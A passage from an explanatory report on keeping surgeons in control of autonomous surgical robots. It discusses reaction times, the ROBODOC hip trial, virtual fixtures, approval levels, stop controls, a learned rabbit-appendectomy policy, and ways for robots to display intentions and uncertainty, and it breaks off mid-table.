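The drilling experiment suggests that one second is not too high an estimate of reaction time. Participants had to press a foot pedal whenever they heard a tone. They took 0.63 seconds with nothing else to do, 1.04 seconds while drilling by hand and 1.15 seconds while drilling with assistance. A supervisor whose hands are free might respond faster to a tone, but tissue starting to tear is much harder to recognise, and any delay in the machine would add to these times.

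The safe margin depends on the operation. *Detection of hand motion during cadaveric mastoidectomy dissections* says that drilling near the facial nerve and inner ear requires "millimetric precision". If the margin there is 2 mm and the surgeon takes one second to respond, an instrument moving at 2 mm/s uses the whole margin in that time. At 50 mm/s, it crosses the margin in 0.04 seconds, before anyone could react, and travels 50 mm in the full second, 25 times the margin. With a 1 cm margin, as there might be in a more open part of the abdomen, a one-second response is fast enough only at speeds up to 10 mm/s.

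A surgeon can't make up for a fast robot by being more vigilant. If an instrument moves at 50 mm/s and the surgeon takes one second to respond, it travels 50 mm in that time. Halving the response time would still let it travel 25 mm, while slowing the instrument to 2 mm/s would cut the distance to 2 mm even with the one-second response.

The 2.7 seconds in the last column is indirect evidence because it comes from a driving experiment. For *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) turned a da Vinci surgeon's console into a driving simulator for 15 licensed drivers. While the car drove itself, the drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. Control passed to them when an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. Some of the alarms were false, and in some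 scenarios another car was approaching.

The drivers took an average of 2.70 seconds to make their first control movement when they avoided a collision and 2.82 seconds when they didn't, which was not a significant difference. Drivers who knew more about their surroundings had fewer collisions in the last two of the four scenarios, but across all four the link was weak and not significant. These results give some support to the idea that understanding the scene matters more than reacting quickly. The researchers had told everyone to look away and had no comparison group that kept watching, so 2.7 seconds is a rough estimate of only how long a distracted supervisor takes to start responding.

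A surgical handover could be slow, because the surgeon may have to put their head back in the console, take hold of the controls and work out where the needle is before doing anything useful. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover. The robot has to detect trouble and signal for help early, and give up control as quickly as possible when the surgeon demands it. Yet researchers who automate parts of operations rarely test either ability.

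### The surgeon can no longer take over

A surgeon who stops the robot in time still has to finish the operation. Robots can make this harder by giving surgeons less practice, both in training and later in their careers.

Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) is the best-known study of the effect on trainees. Beane spent two years observing surgical training at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees gradually do more of the operation. A teleoperated robot lets one surgeon control all the main instruments, so the trainees in the study mostly watched. Only a minority became competent. These trainees specialised in robotic surgery early, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and found chances to operate with less supervision than the rules required.

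The robots Beane studied had no autonomy, so the senior surgeons still made every movement and kept their own skills. If a robot did the suturing itself, both the trainee and the senior surgeon would lose that practice.

Evidence that experienced doctors lose skills after working with AI comes from endoscopy. It applies only indirectly to surgical robots because it concerns spotting growths in the bowel, not handling instruments in an emergency. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of it.

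*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that the critical test of training is whether performance lasts when the guidance is removed. The researchers behind the drilling experiment had tested this with 21 medical students, who trained over five sessions, 11 with the self-stopping drill and 10 without it, and then all operated by hand. Neither group injured any important structure, and the assisted group did not improve significantly less than the other.

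This is good news for assistance that only catches mistakes. The students still held the drill and made every cut, so they were practising the skill they would later need. The result shouldn't be extended to a robot that does the drilling, or to surgeons who go years without drilling themselves.

The surgeon also needs the skills that a takeover requires. A robot will usually hand over when the anatomy is unusual, the bleeding is heavy or the equipment has failed. If it handles all the routine cases, the surgeon will have to take over the hardest ones with little recent practice. Hospitals could test for loss of skill by having surgeons finish partly completed operations in a simulator and checking whether those who rely on robots do worse.

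### What happened with ROBODOC

These problems affected real patients treated with ROBODOC, a robot for hip replacement surgery. Surgeons first used it on a person in 1992, and it spread in Europe long before the FDA cleared it in 2008. It was meant to improve on the hand-held rasps that surgeons usually use to shape the inside of the thigh bone. Rasps can split the bone or leave gaps between the bone and an implant that is supposed to bond with it.

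The surgeon chose the implant and planned its position from the CT scan, then exposed the top of the thigh bone, clamped the leg to the robot and matched the bone to the scan. In early versions, this matching relied on locating metal pins placed beforehand. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, the milling then ran without human interruption except in an emergency.

The robot did a slow, predictable task on rigid bone, and the supervision appeared strong. The surgeon could see the wound, follow the cutting on a screen and pause the robot with a hand-held control. Sensors also stopped it if the bone moved or the cutting force became too high. But nobody was holding the cutter, so the surgeon could no longer feel it press against something it should not touch.

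Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, tested it against hand surgery. They randomly assigned 74 patients to ROBODOC and 80 to a manual operation with the same type of implant, and followed them for two years. In 13 of the 74 robotic cases (18%) the system failed and the surgeons finished by hand. The main results for the others were:

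| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the implant from the bone's axis | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Hips that dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for recurrent dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The last manual figure leaves out two patients who had repeat surgery for infections. Patients in the robotic group scored better on some measures of hip function during the first year, but by two years the scores were the same. Leaving the 13 conversions out of the robotic group could distort the comparison, but even if none of those hips had dislocated, the robotic dislocation rate would still have been 15%, compared with 4% for manual surgery.

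In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle at the side of the hip that steadies the pelvis during walking. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations and concluded that the technology needed more development before widespread use.

#### Lost control, the surgical approach or the machine?

The surgeons don't seem to have lost control of the robot in the ordinary sense. It placed the implants more accurately than people did, which would be unlikely if it had often strayed from the plan. A faster stop button would have made little difference unless someone had realised there was a reason to press it.

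The surgical approach alone can't explain the difference in dislocations. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes*, a review of hip trials, records that Honl and colleagues used an anterolateral approach, which reaches the hip from the front and side and passes close to the gluteus medius. The patients who had manual surgery had the same approach and far fewer dislocations. But the approach could have made the robot more dangerous, because a rigid arm with a spinning cutter needs a clear, straight path into the bone, while a surgeon can more easily angle a hand tool around a muscle. In an earlier American ROBODOC trial, Bargar and colleagues reached the hip from behind.

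Pooled results also suggest that the problem was specific to that combination. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* found 12 dislocations (4.4%) after robotic hip replacements and 4 (0.7%) after manual ones. The trial by Honl and colleagues alone had 11 and 3. If the pool includes that trial, as it probably does, the other trials together had one dislocation in each group, a rate below 1% for both.

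Studies of other patients were more favourable. Nishihara and colleagues (2006) compared robotic milling with hand rasping, using the same CT planning for both groups so that only the cutting differed. Ficuciello and colleagues report that the implants fitted better on X-rays after milling and that no thigh bone fractured during the robotic operations. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* adds that five bones fractured in the hand-rasping group, all in women. *Evidence for robots* describes a 71-patient trial in which severe embolic events (material entering the bloodstream that can block a vessel) were less common with ROBODOC.

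The most likely explanation is therefore that the machine needed more room than this approach could safely give it. Control still failed, but it did so before the cutting began. The robot followed the plan the surgeons had approved, but that plan covered the bone and not the muscle, so the robot could damage the muscle without making any error its sensors would detect. In the terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system tracked the surgeons' reasons about fit and alignment but not their equally important reason to leave the patient able to walk normally.

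The conversions to manual surgery are more encouraging. The surgeons had spent their careers doing this operation by hand, and the team can usually pause to change tools when a bone is half-milled. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that surgeons also successfully converted five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements. When as many as 18% of operations are converted, surgeons routinely need manual skill to use the robot safely. Surgeons who trained mainly on robots might not cope as well, and they would have less time to take over when a bowel is half-sewn.

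### What adverse-event reports can show

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. These included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Common malfunctions included broken or burnt pieces of instruments falling into the patient, electrical sparks, and instruments moving when nobody intended them to.

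These reports are useful for learning how machines break. A manufacturer that sees the same part snapping in several hospitals can redesign it, and a hospital can prepare for the faults that most often force a team to switch to manual surgery. The reports can't be used to calculate the risk of an operation, because the database doesn't count the operations that went well and hospitals don't report everything that goes wrong. A report of a death also isn't proof that the robot caused it.

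The reports are even less informative about autonomy, because most concern teleoperated robots. When an instrument moved unexpectedly, the cause was usually a fault in how the machine copied the surgeon's movements, not a decision by software. The period they cover also ended long before robots began using learned policies to operate on tissue.

Failures of supervision would be hard to find even in newer reports. If the surgeon approves a bad plan and the robot carries it out perfectly, nothing has malfunctioned. If the surgeon notices a misplaced stitch ten seconds too late, the report may record only a leak or a surgeon's error. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know what the robot was doing by itself, what the surgeon could see, when the first warning sign appeared and how long the takeover took.

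## How can limits, approvals and stop controls keep authority with the surgeon?

Before the operation, when there is time to think, the surgeon can set a boundary that an instrument must not cross. Software checks the instrument's position many times a second and can hold it at that boundary, even when the instrument is moving too fast for a surgeon who needs one second to react to stop it 2 millimetres short of a nerve. Approvals make the robot wait for a decision before it goes further. Stop controls are for problems that neither the limits nor the approvals covered.

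### How a virtual fixture works

*Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007) compares a virtual fixture to a ruler. A person draws a line faster and straighter with a ruler than freehand, but still decides where the line begins and ends. Guidance fixtures keep an instrument on a path and act throughout the movement, while forbidden-region fixtures have no effect until the instrument reaches the boundary of the forbidden region.

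The robot can produce this resistance in two ways. One is impedance control, in which the arm is light and moves easily when pushed. The software measures the instrument's position and sets how hard the motors push back. The boundary behaves like a spring, so the instrument has to enter the forbidden region slightly before it meets any force. For example, if the boundary pushes back with 2 newtons for every millimetre, a surgeon pressing with 6 newtons will bring the instrument to rest 3 millimetres inside. A stiffer spring would reduce this distance, but too much stiffness makes the arm unstable. The designer therefore has to set the boundary some distance from whatever it protects.

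Under admittance control, the arm is heavy or strongly geared, and a push doesn't move it directly. A sensor measures the surgeon's force, and the software converts that force into a speed. If the surgeon stops pushing, the arm stops. The software enforces a boundary without a spring by leaving out any movement that would carry the instrument across it. Abbott and colleagues give the da Vinci as an example of an impedance-type robot, and the Steady-Hand Robot, which Johns Hopkins University built for microsurgery, as an admittance-type one.

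Guidance under admittance control follows a short rule. The software splits the surgeon's force into a part along the path and a part across it, and responds less to the second:

**v = k(f_along + c f_across)**

Here v is the instrument's velocity, k is the speed it gains per newton of force, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how freely the instrument can leave the path. If k is 1 millimetre per second per newton, c is 0.2, and the surgeon pushes with 4 newtons along the path and 3 newtons across it, the instrument moves at 4 mm/s along the path and 0.6 mm/s across it. The surgeon pushes at 37 degrees to the path, but the instrument moves at only about 9 degrees to it.

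Changing c changes how much a disagreement with the robot costs the surgeon:

| Value of c | Sideways speed from a 3 N push | Time to move 10 mm off the path | Force needed to move sideways at 3 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mm/s | Never gets there | No force is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.6 mm/s | 17 seconds | 15 N |
| 0.5 | 1.5 mm/s | 7 seconds | 6 N |
| 1 | 3 mm/s | 3 seconds | 3 N |

At c = 1 there is no guidance, while at c = 0 the surgeon can choose how fast to move along the path but can't leave it. Engineers call fixtures with c near zero "hard" and more yielding ones "soft".

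Abbott and colleagues tested this trade-off with the Steady-Hand Robot, whose users followed a wavy line under several levels of guidance. Guidance made them more accurate, though not significantly faster. The users then had to leave the line to reach a target or avoid an obstacle, as a surgeon would if the software had put the fixture in the wrong place. Stronger guidance made this take longer and slightly increased errors.

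A low c suits work where the plan is more reliable than the surgeon's hand, but a higher one is better when the plan may be out of date. *Dynamic virtual fixture on the Euclidean group for admittance-type manipulator* argues for allowing some deviation from the plan, because the scan never matches the patient perfectly and anatomy varies.

A forbidden region can use the same rule, with c set to zero for any push into the region and to one for any push out of it. It is harder to decide whether the surgeon should be able to force a way in. Abbott and colleagues point out that a region whose boundary yields to pressure is, in a sense, no longer forbidden. A separate control, such as a pedal that raises c while the surgeon holds it down, would allow deliberate entry but still block accidental entry.

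#### Moving tissue and remote controls

In soft tissue, the boundary has to move with the tissue. Bowyer and Rodriguez y Baena (2014), in *Dynamic frictional constraints in translation and rotation*, warn that a moving boundary can push the instrument along with it, which reduces the surgeon's control and may endanger the patient. They propose a friction-like constraint that can absorb or redirect the surgeon's effort but never adds to it, so the instrument moves only when the surgeon moves it. The tissue can still shift until a stationary instrument is inside the forbidden region, so the surgeon must always be able to withdraw it.

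*A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes two ways to enforce a boundary, or fixture, in teleoperation. The software can push back on the controls in the surgeon's hands, or it can cancel the command before it reaches the instrument. Abbott and colleagues found that a fixture on the surgeon's side was best at blocking the surgeon's own commands, and one on the patient's side was best when something disturbed the instrument. A push against the hands immediately shows the surgeon that a fixture is acting, whereas a cancelled command can look on the screen like a jammed instrument.

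Fixtures address the problem of reaction time best because they work without anyone having to notice danger. They also stop slips. They do not prevent a bad movement inside the permitted region, and they enforce a misplaced boundary as firmly as a correct one. Ficuciello and colleagues note that on less automated systems, the surgeon has to specify which regions are safe.

### Mako and the limits of precision

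Stryker's Mako, used for knee replacement, is the most familiar clinical example. The surgeon plans the implant's position on a CT scan, and the team fixes trackers to the leg bones so that a camera can follow them. The surgeon pushes the saw through the bone, while the robot's arm keeps it in the planned plane and stops it at the boundary. Attanasio and colleagues consider this kind of assistance solved for specific operations on bone but unsolved in soft tissue. Bone is easier because a tracker fixed to it moves exactly as the bone does. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* gives the example of a knee that bends during surgery, which tracking can account for. If a tracker comes loose, however, the boundary moves with it and no longer matches the bone.

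The best evidence on Mako comes from RACER-Knee, a British trial published in *The Lancet* in August 2026. According to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*, 339 patients at ten hospitals had either Mako surgery or a conventional operation. Vaishya's *RACER-Knee Trial* (2026) describes unusually careful masking. All patients had the same kind of scan, and those in the conventional group had small sham incisions where the robot's tracker pins would have gone, so patients couldn't tell which operation they had received. All 33 surgeons had used Mako before.

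The Mako robot was more precise, with the leg's final alignment differing from the plan by an average of 2.0 degrees, compared with 2.8 degrees without it. But a year later the Mako patients were no better off. They averaged 49.2 on a 100-point scale of how far they could forget about the artificial joint, and the conventional group averaged 50.2. The researchers had looked for a difference of 12 points, and their results rule out a benefit that large. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event. Mako operations took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more.

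The RACER-Knee result was disappointing for robotic assistance. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (Sodhi, Eaton-Brown and colleagues, 2025) had pooled earlier studies and reached the more favourable conclusion in its title, and both of the trial's chief investigators co-wrote it. Stryker paid the extra costs of the trial's robotic operations but, according to the University of Warwick, took no part in the analysis. The result also went against Stryker's commercial interest, so the funding gives little reason to doubt it.

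The trial compared two whole ways of operating, so it can't isolate the effect of the saw's boundary. Its result is still consistent with what would be expected of a fixture, which brings the cut closer to the plan but helps the patient only if the plan was right. Edward Davis, one of the chief investigators, said that surgeons need to understand more about the ideal position for a knee replacement. Vaishya adds that the implants may yet differ in how long they last, and the researchers will follow the patients for ten years.

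### Approving a plan, a step or a single action

A surgeon can approve a robot's work at three levels of detail. They can approve the whole plan, which the robot then carries out, as with ROBODOC and CyberKnife. They can approve each step, such as lifting the appendix or dividing it. Or they can approve every action, such as one stitch or one burst of electric current.

If the surgeon approves smaller actions, the robot can do less between approvals but has to stop more often. A robot that does a five-minute task in 17 steps and reconsiders its next movement every three seconds, as the gallbladder robot SRT-H does, makes 100 choices about how to move. If the surgeon needs four seconds to judge each one, approving them all adds 400 seconds and more than doubles the length of the task. Approving only the 17 steps adds 68 seconds, and the robot then acts for about 18 seconds between approvals.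 Approving only the plan might take a minute or two before the operation and add no time during it, but the robot could then act for the full five minutes on a plan that no longer fits the tissue.

Asking the surgeon to approve every small movement takes time, and it can also give the surgeon less control than asking less often. A surgeon who has approved 60 sensible movements in a row will probably not examine the 61st with much care, and may end up like Article 36's hypothetical person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

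How much each approval covers should depend on what a mistake would do. A robot could move its camera under a general approval, ask before each new step, and ask separately before anything irreversible, such as cutting a duct. It should also ask when it can safely wait for an answer, such as between two stitches. A request made with the needle halfway through the bowel puts pressure on the surgeon to agree.

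The robot's default when the surgeon doesn't answer is just as important. A distracted surgeon causes a delay if the robot waits for an answer, but has in effect approved the action if the robot proceeds unless someone objects. Proceeding by default is faster, but it depends on the surgeon noticing in time, so it belongs only where mistakes are easy to reverse.

Approval prevents the robot from starting something that the surgeon would have refused. It does not help when the surgeon reviews a bad proposal and accepts it, as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms. It also does not prevent poor execution, because the robot can still perform a correctly approved step in the wrong place.

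### Stopping the robot

An emergency stop halts the robot only when someone acts, whereas a hold-to-run control lets the robot move only while someone keeps pressing a switch or pedal, or holding the arm. *MINARO DRS* describes a system for spine surgery in which a large robot carries a small one into position. Its designers judged it too risky to let the large robot move by itself near the patient, so it moves only while somebody grips and steers it. Any arm under admittance control also moves only while someone applies force to it, because its speed is zero when the force is zero.

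Speed and force limits work alongside these controls and need no action from anyone. They protect against different things:

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button or pedal | Harm that develops slowly enough for someone to react | Harm that is too quick, or that nobody notices |
| Hold-to-run switch | Movement after the surgeon has let go, left the controls or collapsed | A surgeon who keeps pressing while looking elsewhere |
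| Speed limit | A long distance travelled before the robot stops | A slow movement to the wrong place |
| Force limit | Crushing or tearing from a hard push | Damage that needs little force, such as a cut or a burn |

Hold-to-run proves only that the surgeon is present and pressing, though it is sometimes presented as proof that the surgeon is in control. A surgeon can rest a foot on a pedal for ten minutes out of habit. Startled people may also tighten their grip when they should let go, so some industrial robots use a three-position switch. The robot runs only in the middle position and stops if the operator releases the switch or squeezes it hard.

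#### Why freezing can be unsafe

Stopping a mill in clamped bone is usually harmless, but a needle held still in moving bowel may tear the tissue. It would be better to let the arm yield to small forces there, so that it follows the bowel but keeps hold of the needle.

Bleeding is more difficult because the right response depends on what the instrument is doing. If a grasper is pinching a bleeding vessel shut, it should keep its grip, because opening the jaws would restart the bleeding. If the vessel is bleeding freely and the robot's arm is blocking the surgeon's access, the arm should withdraw rather than freeze. In either case, electric current should switch off at once, because heat can keep damaging tissue even when the instrument is still.

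A robot therefore needs a safe state for each instrument at each stage of the operation. Designers can work these out by asking, at each step of the procedure, what each instrument is holding, what the tissue will do next, and what would happen if the power failed. Someone then has to test the answers on moving tissue. The stop should also work without the software that decides where to move, since that software may be at fault.

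A safe state gives the team time, but they need a manual fallback to finish the operation. They must be able to release and remove the robot's instruments without power, ordinary instruments must be within reach, and someone in the room must be able to complete the procedure with them. This is easiest when the robot uses standard instruments and operates in the usual way, and hardest in microsurgery, where the robot may be making movements that no human hand can make.

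### Removing the appendix from live rabbits

The learned policy that removed appendixes from live rabbits shows most clearly how these features work together. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, by a team at Seoul National University Hospital and the Seoul company Rosota, describes the policy. To train it without first recording surgeons at a robot's controls, the team fixed small sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments. The sensors measured how far each instrument went in, how it tilted and turned, and how wide its jaws were open.

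A surgeon then operated by hand on four live rabbits, using a grasper to lift the appendix and a second instrument to divide it with electric current. The team recorded 1,003 attempts and kept 849, totaling 135 minutes. They discarded the rest mainly because of poor sensor data. Most attempts were rehearsals in which the surgeon pressed the pedal with the current off. Each rabbit had only one real cut, at the end, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations showed current passing through tissue. The policy had learned when to apply the current almost entirely from rehearsals, which is a good reason not to leave that decision to the policy alone.

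The team had earlier chosen the policy's design by testing 31 candidates in a simulator. The simulator counted violations, in which an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry point, because this could injure a patient's abdominal wall. In one series of designs, the share of runs with a violation rose from 6% to 69% as the average error in copying recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142. Approving the design that copied most accurately would therefore have been the wrong choice.

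#### Why the surgeon chose the phase

The team divided the task into four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. At each moment the policy used only the last 0.2 seconds of images and instrument positions, which is too little to tell how far the operation has got, so it needed a separate signal for the phase. The team originally planned to have a second program identify the phase from the video.

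That program failed. On rabbit cadavers, it typically jumped to the final phase within about 10 seconds. In the live animals, its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the policy's control steps, about the same as picking one of four phases at random. In the simulator, replacing the correct phase with the program's estimate cut the rate of complete, safe approaches from 81% to 25%.

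So the surgeon set the phase by pressing a key. This is approval by step, although the team adopted it only because the automation had failed. It prevented the robot from starting to cut when a program mistook the stage of the operation. But the surgeon did not fully control the timing, because the policy also used the failed program's estimates of how much of the phase had passed and how soon the next would begin.

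#### Five gates before the current

Before any current could flow, the policy's request had to pass five gates:

| Gate | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The request exceeds a set threshold | Firing on a weak signal | A strong signal that is wrong |
| There are two requests in a row | Firing on a momentary error | An error that lasts |
| The cutting instrument's jaws are closed | Current from open jaws touching nearby tissue | Jaws closed on the wrong tissue |
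| The system is armed | Firing before anyone has enabled it | Any mistake made after arming |
| An operator interlock permits it | Firing without a person's permission | A person who permits it wrongly |

The first two gates are weaker than they look because consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false request will probably cause another. If one request in 50 were false and the errors were independent, two false requests in a row would occur only once in 2,500 times, but the actual rate is probably higher.

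None of the first four gates checks what is between the jaws. If the policy had closed them firmly on a loop of bowel, the request could still have passed all four. Only the operator could have recognised the mistake, so the fifth gate was the most important, and its reliability depended on the operator's view and attention.

#### What happened in the four animals

The team tested the policy on four more rabbits, all on one day. In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, compared their starting positions with the range in the demonstrations, and handed control to the policy. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

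| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finished | Policy | Policy | Policy | Surgeon, by hand |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |
| Largest drift from the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not reported |

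In the three successful cases, the policy went from the first approach to the cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. The cutting jaws were closed in every sample recorded while the current was on. All four rabbits survived the week of observation and showed no visible abnormality.

These results are impressive for a learned policy, but the policy did only a short part of the operation and was tested on only four animals. A system with a 50% success rate would have about a 31% chance of succeeding in at least three of four animals.

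The surgeon's involvement was also more demanding than a few keypresses suggest. In the third rabbit, the four phases took 14.7 seconds, an average of less than four seconds each. In that time the surgeon had to watch for trouble and judge when the next phase should begin. A surgeon might manage this for 15 seconds, but it would be exhausting over an hour.

The limits had mixed value. The robot would abort if an instrument strayed 5 millimetres from its entry point, but the policy never came close to doing so. Every breach recorded during the day happened while a person was teleoperating the arms, so the limit would have been at least as useful for people as for the policy it was meant to restrain. The speed limit of 50 mm/s was well below the demonstrations' top speed of 110 mm/s, but a sudden wrong movement at 50 mm/s could still have done harm before the surgeon could take back control.

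The check before handover seems to have been advisory. In two of the three successful cases, the team went ahead even though two of the six measurements were outside the demonstrated range. Nothing went wrong, but a check used this way depends on the team's judgement about which out-of-range measurements matter.

In the fourth rabbit, the left arm was in an awkward position at handover. A robot arm can often bring an instrument to the same point with its joints bent in different ways, some of which leave it little room to move. A program that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before any of the policy's commands affected the tissue, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. The comparison with the demonstrations covered the instruments but not the arm holding them, so checking the joints before handover might have caught the problem earlier.

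This was also the easiest moment to handle a robot's failure, because the policy had not yet moved anything, no current was flowing, and the surgeon had just placed the instruments and knew where they were. None of the four cases tested what would happen if an arm reached its joint limit two seconds into the cut, with the jaws closed and the appendix half divided.

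## How can a robot show its intentions and its uncertainty?

The surgeon who supervised the rabbit operations had only seconds for each phase, so they couldn't wait for a movement and then work out its purpose. Before each action, a supervising surgeon needs to know where the instrument will go, how the software has identified the anatomy, and how likely the software is to be wrong. During the action, they need to know whether it is still going to plan, and afterwards, what the robot did.

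### Drawing the path and labelling the anatomy

The simplest preview of a robot's planned movement is a line drawn over the camera picture. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Augmented Reality in Robotic Surgery* (2022) demonstrates this with a research version of the da Vinci robot moving small objects between pegs. A learned policy works out the path in three dimensions, and the display projects it onto the video as a green line with a white dot for each step. A surgeon who sees the line cross something fragile can object before the instrument moves.

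A path drawn as a line on a flat image shows depth poorly. If the camera looks along the instrument's direction of travel, a path that ends on the surface of a vessel looks the same as one that ends 5 millimetres beneath it. Learned policies also often misjudge depth. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four policies reach for and grasp a loose suture thread, which a human assistant normally does at every stitch. The policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of attempts. They stopped short of the thread or overshot it in 20% to 35% of attempts, while the best policy missed sideways in only 5%. With a surgeon sewing alongside it, that policy completed 92% of stitches, but a flat preview would still have shown its most common mistake least clearly. Drawing the path separately for each eye on a stereo display should help.

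A preview can also show only the movement that the software has already planned. If a policy generates two seconds of movement at a time, the surgeon sees at most the next two seconds of the robot's path.

Coloured labels on the anatomy can expose a different mistake, such as confusing one duct with another. There is fairly good evidence that labels help surgeons choose where to cut. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons marked incision lines for stomach operations, and experts rated the lines. The odds of an unsafe line were a quarter as high with labels as without them. *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* found that AI assistance helped people at several levels of experience recognise the safe entry zone. The largest reduction was in the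 more dangerous error, marking an unsafe area as safe.

Labels may help less when a surgeon has to notice that something has gone wrong. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* showed surgeons videos that included real injuries. In one video, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher with labels, but the uncertainty ranged from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Surgeons with a certificate in endoscopic skill did worse with labels (70.4%) than without them (84.6%). That difference could be due to chance, though it resembles the result of the earlier experiment, in which outlines of arteries and nerves made surgeons miss a loose screw.

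The labels can be wrong. Surgeons who reviewed overlays for oesophagus removal in *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?* complained that labels flickered, missed or misnamed structures, and spread over the planes where the surgeons needed to cut. A program in *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer* coloured something incorrectly in 52.6% of images. Surgeons considered most of these errors harmless, because the false patches lay mainly on instruments or in places where the tissue obviously wasn't. The same errors might be more harmful if a robot steered by the labels. And if a separate policy controls the robot's movement, a correct label doesn't show that the policy is aiming at the highlighted structure.

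### Speaking to the robot

A path to a duct looks much the same whether the robot is going to clip the duct or cut it. A spoken or written announcement, like SRT-H's plain-language instructions, makes clear which it will do, but doesn't show exactly where the instrument will go or whether the software has identified the duct correctly.

The surgeon and the robot also need to agree on what words mean. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (2026), Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues had a teleoperated humanoid hold the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. The surgeon and the robot's operator first had to agree on a common language, because doctors give directions relative to the patient. When a patient faces the camera, their left is on the right of the picture. If a robot says it will clip "the left tube", meaning left in the picture, the surgeon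 could think of the wrong one. *Looking Together ≠ Seeing the Same Thing* (2024) warns that human colleagues can also easily misread the gestures and verbal explanations surgeons use to direct attention. Announcing a step and highlighting its target at the same time would remove much of the ambiguity.

Surgeons have long used speech to control cameras. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* describes AESOP and ViKY, two endoscope holders that respond to voice commands. Speech suits this task because the surgeon's hands are busy and a wrong camera movement is easy to reverse. A newer system, described in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, accepts camera commands in ordinary language and plays back what it recognised, so the surgeon can catch recognition errors.

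Speech recognition is difficult in operating rooms. *NeuroClick* notes that voice control can interfere with the team's conversation and switch on by accident. The researchers watched three brain operations in which people talked constantly through masks and over beeping equipment. Their tooth-click device avoids the noise, and its recognition software scored 98.6% on a measure that penalizes both missed and false clicks. But clicks carry very little information, and the experts interviewed mostly wanted them for simple commands such as start and stop. A few advised against using them in emergencies.

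Spoken corrections can be detailed, but they are slow. "Move the left arm a little towards the liver" takes about two seconds to say, and an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second travels 20 millimetres in that time. Speech is therefore good for choosing the next step or adjusting a slow movement, but an urgent stop needs a pedal or switch.

### How a policy can detect unfamiliar situations

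A learned policy produces a movement for any picture, including one unlike anything in its training. One way to detect this is to train several copies of the policy from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on familiar scenes and diverge on unfamiliar ones. Engineers measure their disagreement as a variance:

**disagreement = average of (each copy's proposal − mean proposal)²**

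Suppose five copies propose advancing by 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1 millimetres. The mean is 5 and the disagreement is 0.004. If they propose 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres, the mean is still 5 but the disagreement is 8. A robot that followed the mean would make the same movement in both cases, so the surgeon would see no difference unless the software reported the disagreement.

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* tested whether disagreement among five copies of a program could predict failure when a robot pulls tissue into a target shape. The copies were trained entirely in simulation, and the tests used ex vivo chicken and cow tissue. The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly. Its change at the first step was a much better guide, because disagreement fell more steeply in runs that went on to succeed. The researchers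 set thresholds for this fall, and when it was too small, the robot asked a person to finish the task by teleoperation.

Left alone, the program would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials. The results depended on which disagreement triggered a request:

| Trigger for a request | Failures missed, out of 21 | Needless requests, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
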